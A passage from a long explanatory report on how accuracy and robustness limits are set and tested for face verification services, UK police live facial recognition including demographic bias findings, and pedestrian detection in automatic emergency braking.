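which is the Level 2 limit. Similarly, 25 people form 300 pairs, which gives 0.54% against a limit of 1%, and 25 genuine comparisons give 6.4% against a limit of 7%. These pairs are not independent, since each person appears in many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

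If the service makes errors during the test, the laboratory uses bootstrapping. It randomly draws a new group of the same size from the people tested, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times, and the service passes if at least 80% of the recalculated rates are below the limit. In FIDO's simulation with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons, a service could make about 23 false accepts and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 at this 80% confidence level, but only 17 at 95%. The lower level makes the test cheaper, but a service whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a one in five chance of passing.

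FIDO has also changed its limits through experience and negotiation. A 2017 draft allowed 3% false rejects, and the 2020 version raised this to 5%. A 2018 draft allowed most types of attack to succeed up to 20% of the time and any type up to 50%. The 2020 version lowered the limit to 7%, and in 2021 FIDO added a level for components with a limit of 15%. Paul Heim, FIDO's director of certification, calls the process "a balancing act" in Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*. Strict limits protect customers, but vendors have to be able to meet them.

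NIST lowered the false match rate it allows from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 because the technology had improved and to bring the limit closer to other standards such as FIDO's, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

Unlike the calculation for the tunnel cameras, none of these reasons is based on the harm that a wrong decision causes. This is understandable for a shared standard, since a false match might expose anything from a library account to a pension. But before accepting the limits, a bank should still multiply them by its own number of applicants and likely attackers.

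### Good and poor images

Face matching algorithms do best on good photographs. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation is a continuing test of algorithms that developers submit. It sets each algorithm to a fixed false match rate and measures how often the algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, using several large collections of government pictures. On visa photographs, which are mostly well lit and taken from the front, the best algorithms miss well under 1% of these matches. Errors are much more common on pictures from kiosks, where people often look away from the camera or are partly out of the frame. The evaluation uses stored pictures, so it doesn't test the app that takes the selfie or attacks on that app.

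The FIDO Alliance tests the whole process with live people. Each person completes ten genuine transactions, and the laboratory must vary conditions such as lighting, pose and expression. The threshold stays fixed throughout, including in the attack tests, so a vendor cannot use a lenient setting for genuine users and a strict one for attackers. This does test robustness, but the pass mark applies to all the transactions together. If a tenth of the transactions took place in dim light, a service could reject a quarter of those and still pass, provided it rejected almost none of the others.

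FIDO also excludes some poor images from the test. In the photograph of the document, the eyes must be at least 90 pixels apart, and the vendor and laboratory agree on image quality, taking into account glare, blur and damage to the document. The test plan can leave out conditions that would only increase false rejects. In terms of the six-part requirement, FIDO narrows the operating conditions more than it tests the severity of the changes. NIST is stricter on this point, at least on paper, because it requires providers to assess performance in conditions, and with devices, much like those of their real users.

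Poor light can also make it impossible to meet both of NIST's limits at once. Suppose that, at a threshold of 80, the bank's service rejects 3% of genuine users in dim rooms. Lowering the threshold to 70 might bring that rate under 1%, but false matches would rise to 1 in 1,000. The provider then has to improve the model or get better pictures, for example by having the app brighten the screen and ask for another selfie.

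### Testing with photographs, screens and masks

The method for attack tests comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3. It distinguishes between tests of the component that detects attacks, the capture subsystem, and the full system including the matcher. NIST's and FIDO's limits apply to the full system. The standard groups attacks into "species", sets of fakes made in the same way from different people's faces. For example, portraits printed on one model of printer are one species, and the same portraits with the eyes cut out are another.

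Testers report results for each species of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species, each presented 100 times. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. ISO/IEC adds that the first system would be better if something else prevented attackers from using that species.

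FIDO's laboratories test face verification against 14 types of attack, called species. Six are Level A attacks, which a layperson could prepare within a day using standard equipment. One example is showing a photograph from social media on a phone screen. The other eight are Level B attacks, which take up to a week and some skill to prepare, such as a paper mask or a video of the victim. Both levels can include deepfakes made with cheap, readily available tools and shown on a screen. FIDO does not test Level C attacks, which include silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes.

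The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people and presents it ten times:

14 species × 15 people × 10 presentations = 2,100 attacks

For face verification, at most 10 of the 150 attacks with each species may succeed, and at most 84 of the 2,100 overall. Both limits are needed. Without the per-species limit, all 84 successes could come from one species, which would then work 56% of the time. Without the overall limit, 140 attacks could succeed.

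These limits apply to the observed results and make no allowance for chance. If 10 of 150 independent attacks succeed, the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. But ten presentations of the same mask are far from independent. In the extreme case where each mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has only 15 trials per species, and the true rate could be as high as 18% even if no attack succeeded.

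An attacker can also try more than once. FIDO requires face verification services to limit users to five transactions. If an attack works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.93⁵ = 30%

A bank could reduce this considerably by sending an applicant to a member of staff after two failures.

A service can stop attacks by rejecting nearly everyone. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore added a combined measure. According to the vendor ID R&D, it is the sum of the attack acceptance rate and the false reject rate. A service that rejected everyone would score 100%, even though it accepted no attacks. The sum weights the two errors equally, so it is more useful for spotting a product that does well on one and badly on the other than for choosing between two good products.

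### Injected video

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the software. The attacker may use a program that simulates a camera, use an emulated phone, or tamper with the data on its way to the server. The video can be a recording or a deepfake, and it has none of the glare or screen edges that can reveal a picture held up to a lens.

Injection is also easier to repeat. According to experts in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can use it in bulk. Yet ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so a service could pass every mask and screen test without any protection against injection.

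The testing duties vary widely:

| Document | What it requires against injection |
|---|---|
| FIDO face verification | The vendor documents its protections and the laboratory checks the documents |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Controls that help confirm a genuine camera, analysis of all submitted media for forgery, and tests against available fakes; no pass mark |
| CEN/TS 18099 | A laboratory attacks the service and also tests genuine users |

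NIST also requires providers to record which kinds of fakes they tested and what share went undetected, and to give customers these figures on request. A bank should ask for them, because without a pass mark the figures are the only way to compare services.

The European standards body CEN published the first edition of its technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024 and a newer edition in 2026. The specification leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107 and does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic hardware. According to the vendor iProov (2026), its test method has two stages. The laboratory first tries several injection methods, such as emulators or altered network traffic. If one works, the laboratory uses it to deliver a range of false videos and checks whether the service detects them. The result shows the provider which layer of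 its defence failed.

iProov's own test illustrates a limit of this approach. Ingenium, a British laboratory, spent 40 days on it under a scheme of its own that builds on CEN/TS 18099, with at least three injection methods and 15 false videos or images. No method worked, so the laboratory never delivered the false material. This is good evidence for the outer defence but no evidence about the inner one. If an attacker finds a new way in, the test gives no idea how many deepfakes the service would catch. A buyer could ask for a second test with the outer defence switched off.

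iProov also reports that the service rejected 1.3% of genuine users, against a permitted 15%. With a limit that lenient, a service could turn away about one customer in seven and still pass.

An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development. The French standards body AFNOR proposed it in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024). In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, an ISO committee member expected the work to take three years, which would put completion around 2028. The new standard is likely to weight attacks by difficulty, and experts are discussing a minimum list of attack methods. The European technical specification for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, already requires injection tests and documented evidence.

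### Deepfakes against certified products

Published certification results show very low error rates. *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* (The Paypers) reports that iProov's product accepted no attacks and rejected 0.14% of genuine users in more than 10,000 tests. *BixeLab joins FIDO face verification program certifies Aware* (Biometric Update, October 2025) reports that a second vendor, Aware, had a false non-match rate of zero in independent tests.

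These results are skewed in vendors' favour because vendors who fail have no reason to share their reports. A FIDO laboratory may send its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may pass it on to anyone else. NIST's rule is better for buyers because it requires providers to publish the results of their biometric tests, at least in summary.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less reassuring but also weaker. Biometric Update's *injection attack detection* page lists a demonstration in which iProov got past the live-person checks of financial apps with a readily available face-swapping tool. iProov sells a competing product, and it is unclear from the listing whether the apps used certified services. iProov also reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740% in 2025. This shows more interest among attackers but not weaker defences, because the number of attacks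 and the share that succeeded are not given. In early 2026, Ingenium's representative called detection of presentation attacks "fairly mature" in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. The article describes injection as the industry's main fear for the year.

This evidence suggests that the best products can stop the attacks that laboratories try, but it does not measure how often deepfakes succeed against certified products in daily use. To measure that, an independent team would have to buy access to several certified services and attack them without warning.

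### What a laboratory pass predicts

Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a system resists old attacks than that it resists new ones. ISO/IEC states that error rates for one set of fakes cannot be assumed to apply to another. With fingerprints, for example, small changes in material, moisture or thickness create tens of thousands of possible kinds of fake, and even a test with hundreds of thousands of presentations would not cover a new material.

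According to a public comment that NIST (2020) received on an earlier version of its guidelines, testers can list static attacks and set a maximum success rate for them, but stolen, modified or synthetic digital images keep changing. The comment described the 10% limit then in the guidelines as far too high and suggested 0.1% over at least 1,000 tests, with a 5% limit on false non-matches. This would give much better protection, but 1,000 failed attacks would only show, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Showing 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

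FaceTec, another vendor, asked NIST to require a successful attack rate of zero. No test can prove that a system's rate is zero. The requirement would be workable if it meant only that no attack may succeed during the test, but laboratories and vendors would then have a reason to prefer easy attacks.

FIDO requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes and materials for its fakes well before the test. This lets vendors fix weaknesses and helps keep laboratories consistent. But a vendor can also train its software on those exact fakes, which is the problem Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to avoid when they discouraged training on their test corruptions. FIDO reduces this risk by requiring the laboratory to tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product. Keeping those four secret until the test would reduce it further.

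The strongest argument for certification is that most fraudsters probably start with cheap attacks. A service that resists photographs, videos and paper masks forces them to spend more time and money on each attempt. This benefit is substantial enough that a bank should be reluctant to use a service without it. The argument fails when someone packages a difficult attack into a cheap tool, as has happened with face-swapping. FIDO therefore expects attacks to move between levels and plans to update its requirements as they do.

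### Recertification and monitoring

The usual response to new attacks is to test again. Under FIDO Alliance policy, a face verification certificate lasts three years, and the vendor then has another six months to complete a new certification. If someone finds a software vulnerability, or the vendor makes a significant update, the vendor must submit an impact analysis. FIDO then decides whether the product needs another test.

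Deepfakes can improve a lot in the three years a certificate lasts. FIDO can change its requirements immediately in an emergency, but the change applies only to new certifications, and existing ones stay valid. It can also suspend a certificate after at least 30 days' notice, and revoke it if the suspension lasts more than 180 days. FIDO does not announce suspensions, but it removes the product from its public list, so a bank should check the list regularly. NIST requires "periodic" independent tests without setting an interval. The bank's contract could set one, such as every year and after every major model update.

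Monitoring can catch attacks that appear between tests. NIST requires providers to run a fraud management programme, track how well their fraud checks work and inform customers of suspected and confirmed fraud. It also recommends checking signals that do not depend on the face, such as many applications from one device or a phone number that has recently moved to another SIM card. These signals can expose an injection attack even when the video has no visible flaws, because attackers who make many attempts tend to leave patterns.

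Monitoring can miss successful deepfakes, however, because they look like ordinary approved customers. The bank may learn of one only months later, when a loan goes unpaid or a victim complains. A low count of detected attacks can therefore mean either that there are few attacks or that the service is missing them. To find out which, the bank could have testers submit new kinds of fakes to the live service every month and count how many get through. The provider could add each successful fake to its own tests, report the results by species, and check that the fix has not increased false rejects.

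## Live facial recognition by police

British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted or missing people in public places. A camera films a street, and software compares every face it detects with a watchlist of photographs of these people. If a face's similarity to a photograph reaches the decision threshold, which the police set, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. No British statute limits how often the software may flag the wrong person, and the limit in national guidance is easy to meet, so in practice the threshold serves as the requirement.

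### Searching a watchlist

A watchlist search makes one comparison for every photograph on the list. As with repeated attempts at an identity check, each one adds to the chance of a false match. If *f* is the chance that the software matches two different people and the list has *N* photographs, the chance that someone who is not on the list triggers a false alert is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

which is close to *N* × *f* when *f* is very small. A crowd of *C* people then produces about *C* × *N* × *f* false alerts.

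A matcher that only just met NIST's limit for identity checks, one false match in 10,000, would be useless on the street, because with a watchlist of 10,000 it would wrongly flag 63% of passers-by. Doubling either the watchlist or the crowd doubles the number of false alerts, although the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, national guidance for police forces, gives watchlist size less weight than crowd size.

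Testers measure two rates. The true identification rate is the share of walks past the camera by people on the watchlist that lead to a correct alert. The false identification rate is the share of walks past the camera by people not on the watchlist that lead to an alert. During a normal deployment, a force can count its false alerts but not the wanted people it missed, because nobody knows how many walked past. The College of Policing explains that to measure misses, a force has to put known people, such as its own staff, on a separate watchlist and have them walk past the camera. It also warns forces not to focus too much on recognising everyone on the list, because false alerts may rise too far.

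### The 2023 test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NEC's NeoFace software for two forces that use it, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, which gave around 4,000 walks.

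The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against two watchlists. The first held about 178,000 custody photographs of people who were not volunteers, so any alert for a volunteer was false. It had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The second added the volunteers' photographs, to measure how often the software recognised them. Both lists were about 20 times as long as any that police had used, because a normal list would have produced too few false alerts to analyse. The laboratory then scaled the false alert rate down to match a list of 10,000, close to the size of the Met's.

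| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts in about 4,000 walks, list of 178,000 | Expected rate, list of 10,000 | Expected false alerts in a crowd of 38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | below 0.004% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | below 0.004% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 10 | 0.014% | 5 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 12 | 0.017% | 6 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 | 0.027% | 10 |
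| 0.56 | 94% | 46 | 0.065% | 25 |

(The last column applies each rate to the busiest of the five days.)

The face detection setting also matters. When it is looser, the software also compares faces that are less clear or turned further from the camera. At a threshold of 0.60, looser detection recognised about as many volunteers as lowering the threshold to 0.58, with 12 false alerts instead of 19. The difference is small for a test of this size, but it suggests that a provider should try other settings before lowering the threshold.

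Crowding reduced recognition from 91% of volunteers, when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, to 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the software recognised only 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm, against 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the view. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33 °C heat. The replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles, and recognition dropped until the laboratory adjusted the detection settings. A force that relied on the default settings would have missed more people that afternoon and might not have noticed.

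### A day's false alerts

On 16 July 2022, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street. With a list of 10,000, the default threshold and looser face detection, the expected number of false alerts is

38,000 × 0.017% ≈ 6

This estimate is quite uncertain because the 12 false alerts in the test came from only seven volunteers. A rough calculation, treating each volunteer as one independent case, gives a plausible range of 3 to 13 a day.

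With six false alerts, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there are 20 (an invented number), the software should find about 18 of them, and three-quarters of all alerts will be correct. If there are only two, about one alert in five will be correct, even though the software works just as well. With 20 wanted people, lowering the threshold to 0.56 would find about one more of them but produce 18 more false alerts.

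Some real deployments have reported fewer false alerts than the test would predict. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. At NPL's rates for NeoFace, that many scans would produce about 55 false alerts with a list of 10,000, or five or six with a list of 1,000. A short list or a high threshold could explain the low number. A high threshold might also have contributed to the lack of correct alerts, though possibly nobody on the list passed through.

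Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the Met compared 1.28 million faces up to mid-2024, which led to 561 arrests or other disposals. At NPL's rate of about 1 in 6,000, there would have been about 210 false alerts, and the director says there were fewer. These figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

The College's guidance suggests a false alert rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios, based on operational experience. This would have allowed 38 false alerts on that day in Oxford Street. With a list of 10,000, every threshold in the table meets the limit easily. An older version of NeoFace had a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000 in earlier police trials, with lists of 2,000 to 4,000, so the limit is little stricter than what the old software achieved. In practice, the senior officer responsible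 for the deployment decides how many false alerts are acceptable for its purpose.

### Differences between groups

The same threshold also determines how unequally false alerts fall. Mansfield counted the volunteers who had at least one false alert against the list of 178,000:

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 |
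| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The imbalance became statistically significant at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where Black volunteers had a disproportionate share of the false alerts. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operationally possible, and judged the software equitable at that level.

This judgement partly reflects how few false alerts there were. At 0.60, all seven affected volunteers were Asian or Black. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance of that would be about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because it tests a pattern already visible in the data. Even so, the lack of statistical significance does not prove equal treatment, because the test was too small to settle the question. The same applies to misses. The software recognised 83% of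 Black women and 90% of the other volunteers, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

At a match threshold of 0.56 and with a watchlist of 10,000, the expected average false alert rate is about 1 in 1,500, which meets the College of Policing's guideline. Mansfield separately estimated rates for demographic groups, using still photographs and a watchlist that resembles the Met's arrest records. The estimate is 1 in 920 for Black women, which is too high to meet the guideline, and 1 in 5,800 for White men.

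NPL has since applied the limit to each group. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a rival product, which NPL tested on the 2022 video and which scores matches on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of volunteers, with an expected false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. At 50, the average rate was still only 1 in 1,900, but the rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, so NPL judged the software inequitable at that setting. With a list of 1,800 and the same threshold, the rate for Black women falls to about 1 in 3,700, and NPL judged the software equitable.

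Applying the limit to each group is a clear improvement on applying it to the average. Shortening the watchlist makes false alerts rarer for everyone but does not change the ratio between groups. That may be good enough for an occasional deployment, but less so for fixed cameras, which film the same residents repeatedly. The Met piloted such cameras in Croydon from October 2025. False alerts also tend to recur for the same people. At a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts came from three volunteers.

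### What the Bridges judgment required

Police have a legal duty to look for such differences. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) explains. One was that the force's rules left officers too much choice over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Another concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

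The Law Gazette reported that the force had not done enough to make sure that the software was free of racial or gender bias. The judges faulted the force for not finding out whether the software was biased, either through its own checks or through an independent test, but they did not find that it was biased. The ruling therefore created a duty to investigate but did not set a standard for the software to meet. Mansfield's test is a check of this kind for one version of one product. A force that changes its software, lowers its threshold or greatly lengthens its watchlist would have good reason to check again.

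### The dispute over stored images

Police also search stored photographs after a crime, for example to identify someone filmed by a doorbell camera. All UK forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database uses software from another company, Cognitec. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for it, using the 2022 volunteers' photographs and a database of about 180,000:

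| Threshold | Correct person returned | False positives, all searches | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A false positive here occurs when a search returns a candidate even though the person searched for is not in the database. This puts the candidate at risk of becoming a suspect. The candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so false positives should be more common in real use than in the test at the same threshold and image quality.

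Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but creates a different inequality. At that setting, the software returned the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

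At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with potential matches from 14,000 to 3,500. These figures don't separate correct matches from wrong ones, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. Most of the missing leads may have been false, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches on NPL's photographs. But those photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, and even a correct match may score low on a blurred CCTV picture, so the police may have lost many good leads too. They could find out by repeating old searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting the correct and wrong candidates for each group.

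Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. That is an important safeguard, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a wrong match, and NPL did not test how well officers catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office and the council also refused to publish the threshold. The officers' review is a reason to publish it, because officers need to be more sceptical when they see many wrong candidates.

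The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested this software. According to the Home Office, the new software has settings at which its performance does not vary significantly between groups. The department planned an operational trial for early 2026 and now expects forces to be able to adopt the software from 2027.

### How well volunteers represent the public

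NPL's tests have drawn opposite interpretations. Big Brother Watch (2023) said that Mansfield's results confirmed race and sex biases and left police to limit those biases through their choice of settings. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* instead emphasises that some settings produce no significant differences between demographic groups. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether police can be trusted to stay at those settings, which laboratory tests cannot establish.

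Critics can also question whether the volunteers resembled the people police scan, and Mansfield records several limits that support this criticism. The volunteers were acting extras and police cadets, told to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not cover rain or darkness. The laboratory photographed most volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked, whereas police may have only an old picture of a suspect.

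Most of these differences would make the software look better at finding wanted people than it is. They matter less to innocent passers-by, because someone looking at a phone or walking in the dark is more likely to go unrecognised than to be matched to a stranger. Mansfield responds to the point about phones that the test concerned faces the software could process. He also notes that compressing the saved video may have made the results worse than they would be in live use.

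Leaving out some groups is more serious for false alerts. The laboratory did not analyse the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity because it wanted larger numbers from the three biggest groups. The youngest volunteers were 12, and the College of Policing's *Watchlist* warns that children up to 13 are harder to recognise and to tell apart. Only seven of the roughly 400 volunteers had false alerts at the default threshold, too few for a firm comparison even between the three main groups. Ten times as many volunteers would probably have given about 70 people with false alerts.

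The tests also provide little evidence about false matches between relatives. In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. In Mansfield's test, photographs of two identical twins had similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.8, far above the default threshold, while a pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers. Two pairs are too few to show how often a sibling would trigger an alert.

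Data from deployments could fill some of these gaps. Police scan far more faces than a laboratory could recruit, in all weather, and they often learn who someone is after a stop. If each force published its false alerts by demographic group, along with its threshold and watchlist size, outsiders could check whether laboratory predictions hold. They would also need an estimate of each group's share of the crowd, which would be harder to get.

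### The rules in 2026

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court rejected the claim in April in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The judges found that the policy, unlike the one in Bridges, has clear criteria for watchlists and locations. It allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

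The claimants did not argue that the Met had breached the equality duty, so the ruling did not decide how thoroughly a force must test for bias or which threshold it should use. Big Brother Watch (2026) told the government that ten forces owned live facial recognition technology by February 2026. Each force still makes those decisions under general law and national guidance.

The government plans to replace this arrangement. The Home Office promised a specific law, mandatory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a code of practice that all forces must follow in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The announcement includes no maximum error rate. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera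 Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how national technical standards would emerge. He had seen practice differ between forces. As of mid-November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

The code could not simply prescribe a threshold of 0.60, because scores are not comparable between products or versions. It could instead limit the false alert rate for each demographic group, with the longest watchlist a force intends to use, and require a new test after every major update. The College's figure of 1 in 1,000 would be a weak limit, because both NeoFace and Corsight's software had average false alert rates of about 1 in 6,000 at settings where they recognised 89% of the volunteers.

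## Pedestrian detection for automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent crash. These systems usually recognise pedestrians with software that analyses images from a forward-facing camera. The car may have only a second or two to act, so nobody can review the software's output the way police officers review alerts. The US government has set a numeric requirement for these systems, but it applies to the whole car, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how often the camera software may miss a pedestrian.

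### The American rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main speed requirements. The brakes must engage automatically at up to 90 mph if the car is about to hit another vehicle, and at up to 45 mph if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The car must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, it must brake but need not prevent the crash.

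In the pedestrian tests, a mannequin crosses the road from either side, stands in the car's path or moves along it. In one scenario, a child-sized mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. Test speeds go up to about 40 mph. Testers repeat some scenarios in darkness, with low beams and with high beams, but run the hidden-child test only in daylight. NHTSA can pick any speed within each scenario's range, which makes it hard to tune a system to the test.

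The car must avoid contact in every run, but passing a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. A car that hits the mannequin in one out of 20 approaches still has a 54% chance of completing 12 independent runs without contact.

The rule also includes two tests for false braking, in which the system must not brake sharply. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, describes as a temporary cover for unsafe sections of road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Neither test includes anything shaped like a person, so a camera system that misclassifies signposts as pedestrians could pass both.

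The tests exclude rain, snow, fog and a low sun straight ahead. The fixed specification for the mannequins does not include reflective clothing. A car can therefore comply with the rule without any evidence that it recognises a road worker in reflective clothing at night or a child in the rain.

### Too hard for 2029?

Most manufacturers must comply with the rule by 1 September 2029, and small ones have an extra year. In November 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the rule to correct an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario but kept the 2029 date. An industry association sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold.

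On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 date still applies.

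In tests by AAA, a US motoring organisation, the systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. That is still far from meeting a rule that allows no contact at all. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new light vehicles in the US already have some form of emergency braking under a voluntary commitment. The rule would therefore mainly add a minimum level of performance.

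Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the two-year delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, so the delay could result in several hundred additional deaths, though fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. The best argument for the delay is that a system rushed to meet the pedestrian tests might brake for things that are not there. The rule's two false-braking tests would probably not reveal this problem, and better tests would address it more directly than extra time would.

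### European tests

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the EU and many other countries, sets an easier pedestrian test. A child-sized dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight while the car approaches at up to 60 km/h. The regulation allows a small share of runs to fail. It also allows for worse performance in other conditions, but the system must not switch off or drastically change its behaviour in them. This robustness requirement covers rain and darkness but has no pass mark.

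Euro NCAP, a consumer rating programme, also tests at night. It awards points, so a car that does badly loses stars but can still be sold. Its test protocols up to 2025 specified dry weather and visibility of at least 1 km, so they left out the same bad weather as the American rule.

### From stopping distance to recognition

To turn a rule about the car into one about its camera, a manufacturer can start from the stopping distance. If the car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

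*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road needs about 26 metres to stop, and one travelling at 45 mph needs about 35 metres, assuming a half-second delay followed by braking at 8 m/s². The software must recognise the pedestrian before the car gets that close.

If late recognition makes a car start braking 5 metres too late, it hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 5) = 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h, assuming it decelerates at 8 m/s². At 60 km/h, a car covers those 5 metres in 0.3 seconds, during which a camera running at ten frames a second records three frames. Missing three frames in a row is therefore harmless when the pedestrian is far away but can be fatal near the last possible braking point. A requirement for the software has to limit runs of missed frames as well as the overall share of frames missed.

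### From hazard to numbers in SMIRK

Carmakers rarely publish how they set robustness requirements for pedestrian detection. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper presents a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

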